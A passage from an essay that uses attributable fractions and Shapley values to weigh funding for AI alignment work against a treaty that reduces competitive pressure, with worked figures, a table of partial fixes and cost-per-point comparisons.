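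To find what the second program adds, the foundation has to subtract the benefit of the first from the benefit of both together. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* gives this formula for removing a risk factor after others have been removed. If the institute succeeds completely, the treaty adds 15 − 12, or 3 points. If the treaty comes first, the institute adds 4 points. The second program is worth more when the first might fail, because it also serves as insurance. If the institute has a 50% chance of solving misalignment and otherwise achieves nothing, the treaty prevents 3 points if the institute succeeds and 11 if it fails, for an average of 7.

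Redundant catastrophes lead to the opposite mistake. A foundation that evaluated the two programs separately would give neither any credit for the 5 redundant points, because neither program alone would prevent any of them, even though the two together would prevent all 5.

Shapley values solve the accounting problem, since the institute could report 8 points and the treaty organization 7. It is less clear whether they help anyone choose what to fund. Sempere imagines two donors with $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and produces 15 units of benefit, while two smaller projects each need one donation and produce 10 units. If both donors choose the joint project, each can truthfully claim all 15 units, yet the smaller projects would have produced 20 in total. Sempere concludes that donors should maximize their Shapley value, which is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a smaller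 one.

This is good advice if the donors can coordinate. But suppose one has already given $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. The other can either complete that project, for a total of 15 units of good, or support a smaller one, for a total of 10. Maximizing the Shapley value would lead the second donor to choose the smaller project. A funder should instead compare the totals that each available decision would produce, given what others are likely to do.

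### What a partial fix would prevent

All these shares assume that a cause is removed completely, which no program is likely to achieve. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* quotes critics of average attributable fractions who note this assumption. But a funder usually has to decide whether the next improvement is worth its cost.

Suppose a new method halves misalignment, meaning that it prevents half of the misalignment-only catastrophes and half of the mixed ones. Suppose also that a treaty halves competitive pressure, meaning that it prevents half of the competition-only catastrophes and half of the mixed ones. Assume that the two work independently and that no prevented catastrophe is replaced by another.

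| Program | Misalignment only | Competition only | Both | Total risk | Points prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 4% | 3% | 8% | 15% | 0 |
| Halve misalignment | 2% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 6 |
| Halve competitive pressure | 4% | 1.5% | 4% | 9.5% | 5.5 |
| Do both | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 5.5% | 9.5 |

The separate benefits add up to 11.5 points, but the two programs together prevent 9.5. The overlap is only 2 points, compared with 8 when both remedies are complete, because a partial remedy leaves more mixed scenarios for the other program to prevent. Adding the benefits of two small programs may therefore be accurate enough for a rough budget.

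Cost can outweigh the difference in shares. On the same assumptions, reducing misalignment by a tenth lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 points, and reducing competitive pressure by a tenth lowers it by 1.1. If the alignment work costs $1 billion and a treaty that reduces competitive pressure costs $500 million, the treaty prevents 2.2 points per billion dollars and the alignment work 1.2, even though misalignment has the larger share by both methods. If the alignment work is certain to succeed but the treaty has only a 40% chance of being signed, the treaty's expected benefit falls to about 0.9 points per billion, and the alignment work becomes the better choice.

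The assumption that the method works equally well in both rows is probably too generous if it is slow or expensive, because developers in a race may skip it. If the method prevented half of the misalignment-only catastrophes but only a tenth of the mixed ones, it would prevent 2.8 points instead of 6. A fast, cheap method could prevent a much larger share of the mixed catastrophes, which account for most of the risk.
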